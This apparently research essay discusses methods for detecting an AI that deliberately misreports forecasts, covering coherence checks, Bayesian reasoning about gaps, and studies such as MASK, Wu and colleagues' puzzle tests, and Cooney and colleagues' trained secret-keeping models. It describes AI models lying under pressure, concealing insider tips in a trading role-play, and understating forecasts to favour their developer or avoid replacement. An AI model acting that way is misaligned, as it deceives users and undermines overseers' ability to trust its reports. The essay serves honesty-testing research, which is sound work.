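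Some innocent errors lean consistently in one direction, as deliberate understatement would. When Potash gave Gemini 3.8 Flash invented claims with several linked parts and evidence given only in words, the model's direct answers averaged 0.32 lower in log-odds than its rebuilt ones, which is like cutting the odds by about a quarter. If the claims had been about Google's legal troubles, a tester might have suspected Gemini of protecting the company that made it.

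Honest forecasts can also produce gaps when they influence events. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if depositors read a forecast of 10% and leave their money in, but a 60% chance if they read a forecast of 60% and withdraw it. Either forecast would be correct if published. Fluri and colleagues call such forecasts fixed points and note that their checks don't allow for more than one. An AI that used one fixed point to forecast the whole and the other to forecast the parts would show a gap without misreporting anything.

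Bayes's rule shows how much a gap should raise suspicion. Let r be the share of question sets on which the AI misreports, t the chance of a large gap when it does, and f the chance of a large gap when it doesn't. The probability that it misreported, given a large gap, is:

rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

Suppose 80% of misreported sets have a large gap. The table gives the result for three base rates r and two values of f.

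| Share of sets misreported | Large gaps in 30% of honest sets | Large gaps in 2% of honest sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 29% |
| 10% | 23% | 82% |
| 50% | 73% | 98% |

If a forecaster of ordinary coherence misreports one set of forecasts in a hundred, a large gap between its overall forecast and the one implied by its component forecasts is still almost certainly an honest error. The same gap is much stronger evidence of misreporting if the AI is normally very coherent, so a tester has to measure the AI's usual gaps before treating a large one as suspicious.

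Several gaps are weaker evidence of misreporting than they would be if they were independent, because an AI that is bad at adding up its forecasts will have gaps on all five sets even if it is honest. In the first column, a gap is 2.7 times as likely from a misreport as from an honest answer, so five independent gaps would raise the probability of misreporting from 1% to 58%. Gaps with a shared cause would raise it by less.

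A gap can even be evidence that the AI is honest. An AI that misreports by following a careful rule, such as imagining a bad poll, may be more coherent than when it answers honestly but carelessly. If 10% of its misreports leave a large gap, compared with 30% of its honest answers, then finding a large gap lowers the probability that it is misreporting from, say, 10% to 3.6%.

### Inferring lies from inconsistent answers

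In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) inferred deception from inconsistency, using puzzles instead of forecasts. They gave 16 models lists of facts such as "Lucy can contact Brenda" and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. In half the puzzles, one link in the chain was missing, so the right answer was no.

Wu and colleagues calculated two scores. The intention score compares a model's accuracy on complete and broken chains. A model that does much better on complete chains tends to invent missing links, and one that does much better on broken chains tends to overlook existing links. The behaviour score is the share of broken chains on which the model wrongly answers the full question but correctly answers a shorter one about the same missing link. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the shorter question as the model's belief and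 the answer to the full question as its statement. They accept that neither score proves deception alone, since the intention score could reflect a consistent error and the behaviour score could reflect guesswork. But in most models, both scores rose as the chains grew longer, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. They took this as strong evidence of deception.

An honest but limited model would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model always solves short puzzles, solves 60% of long ones, and assumes a chain is complete whenever the model loses track. It gets every complete chain right and 60% of the broken ones, so its intention score is log(1/0.6) = 0.51 and its behaviour score is 0.40. If the chains get longer and it solves only 40% of the long puzzles, the scores rise to 0.92 and 0.60. They rise together because both measure how often the model loses track.

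Shkolnikov similarly objects that a later answer to an easier question doesn't show what the model believed when it answered the harder one, and that uneven errors can come from ordinary limits on ability. Wu and colleagues also didn't show that a model gained anything by misleading the user about who could contact whom. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a stricter standard, labelling a changed or contradictory answer as deception only if there is further evidence that the model meant to mislead.

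In another experiment, Wu and colleagues added a message in which the user said they had a strong intuition that a path existed. This pushed the two models tested, GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B, towards inventing links, but it hardly changed the inconsistency between their long and short answers. A tester who measures only inconsistency may therefore miss the effect of such pressure on what a model says.

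### Giving the AI a reason to mislead

The MASK benchmark tests honesty by varying the pressure on a model. Each of its 1,500 examples is about a settled fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for example by asking it to write a press statement. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, with two more indirect questions for yes/no facts. The model has lied if it answers consistently without pressure but contradicts that answer under pressure.

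Because the belief comes from the model's own neutral answers, a model can be wrong without lying. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The negative correlation may partly reflect the scoring, since a model can be scored as lying only if its neutral answers are consistent, and larger models gave consistent answers more often. Ten leading models of early 2025, all since superseded, lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of examples. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its reply agreed with their verdict 84% of the time.

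A tester can do the same with forecasts by having the AI forecast the election once with no stated purpose and once after reading that a forecast above 30% will lead to its replacement by another model. The added text must not contain evidence about the election, because that would give the AI an honest reason to change its forecast. For this reason, Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that cited new evidence. A third version should add an irrelevant remark of similar length, because Andrews and Sarkar found that such remarks alone can increase incoherence tenfold.

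This comparison would detect the AI that pretends to have seen a bad poll, because its forecast for the three parties would fall from 45% to 29% when it had a reason to answer low. The comparison uses the same forecast under two conditions, so it doesn't require adding up the parts.

Adding up the parts is useful when an AI's reason to mislead comes from the subject of the question. Suppose an AI made by one company forecasts whether regulators will fine that company next year. The question has no neutral version, and comparing the forecast with those for other companies isn't enough, because the company may really be less likely to face a fine. Checking whether the parts add up avoids this problem because it compares the AI's forecast with its other forecasts for the same company.

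For example, the tester could ask the AI for the probability that its developer's first fine of the year will be for a data breach, for misleading advertising, or for anything else, and separately for the probability of any fine. Suppose the probabilities for the three categories sum to 25%, but the AI gives any fine a 10% chance, a gap of 15 points. If the average gap for five similar companies is four points, the developer's gap is 11 points larger. This excess favours the developer, because the overall forecast makes a fine look less likely than the detailed forecasts imply. A uniform lean towards 50% can't explain the excess, because it adds the same amount to every company's gap when the number of categories is the same.

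The tester should then put the same questions to models made by the other five companies. If each model's headline forecast is too low for its own developer, that suggests favouritism. If every model shows a large gap for the same company, the cause is more likely to be something about that company or the questions about it. The tester can check for self-interest in the same way, by asking whether the AI's developer will restrict or retire it. Potash found that gaps with innocent causes vary a lot from item to item, so one company's gap proves little, and the comparison needs many sets of questions. The comparison would also miss an AI that understated both the parts and the whole so that they still added up.

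Even a consistent shift in the developer's favour might not be a deliberate lie. The model could have learned from the developer's own optimistic publicity, or its training could have made it cautious about naming the company. Shkolnikov suggests testing whether the false answer depends on its chance of misleading someone. He had two models play a stock trader who had used inside information and then report to a manager. When the prompt said the manager didn't already know about the tip, one model's preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher and the other's was 13 points higher. These differences depended heavily on wording, and were only eight points and one point when the questions were framed negatively.

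Another useful test is to reverse the reward. Shkolnikov told the trader to maximise returns, and this increased concealment even when concealment would lose it the gains. He calls the comparison exploratory, but it shows how a prompt can make a model less candid even when the model isn't pursuing the goal in the prompt. In the election test, an AI that understates its forecast to avoid being replaced should stop when a low forecast would get it replaced.

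### Testing the check on known lies

No published study appears to have applied an aggregation check to forecasts that an AI was suspected of misreporting. The error rates in the Bayes calculation are therefore assumptions, and researchers would need a set of forecasts known to be lies to measure them.

Confirmed examples of a model lying are hard to make. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a fair test of a lie detector needs models that demonstrably believe the opposite of what they say, and that demonstrating this is itself a form of lie detection. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it automatically. The researchers examined seven existing families of models built to hide things and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

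Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that reason openly about a secret and then deny it in their answers. One reasons that the user is female and uses feminine word forms in French, but denies having any information about the user's gender. When a prompt told a model to lie, three detectors that used the models' activations or output probabilities had median accuracies of 81% to 85%, averaged over lies and honest answers. On the 13 trained models, their accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is chance. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 82%, partly because that reasoning had also been used to verify the models' beliefs. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

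Researchers could test the aggregation check on a model built in the same way. They would train it to work out a forecast in its reasoning and then state a lower one whenever the subject was its developer. They would ask it about the parts and the wholes in separate sessions, and treat the forecasts in its reasoning as its beliefs. They could then measure how often its misreports and its honest answers left a large gap, and use those rates to replace the assumed 80% and 30%, respectively. The result would apply only to models that lie the way this one does, so the researchers would also need to test versions trained to keep their false forecasts coherent.
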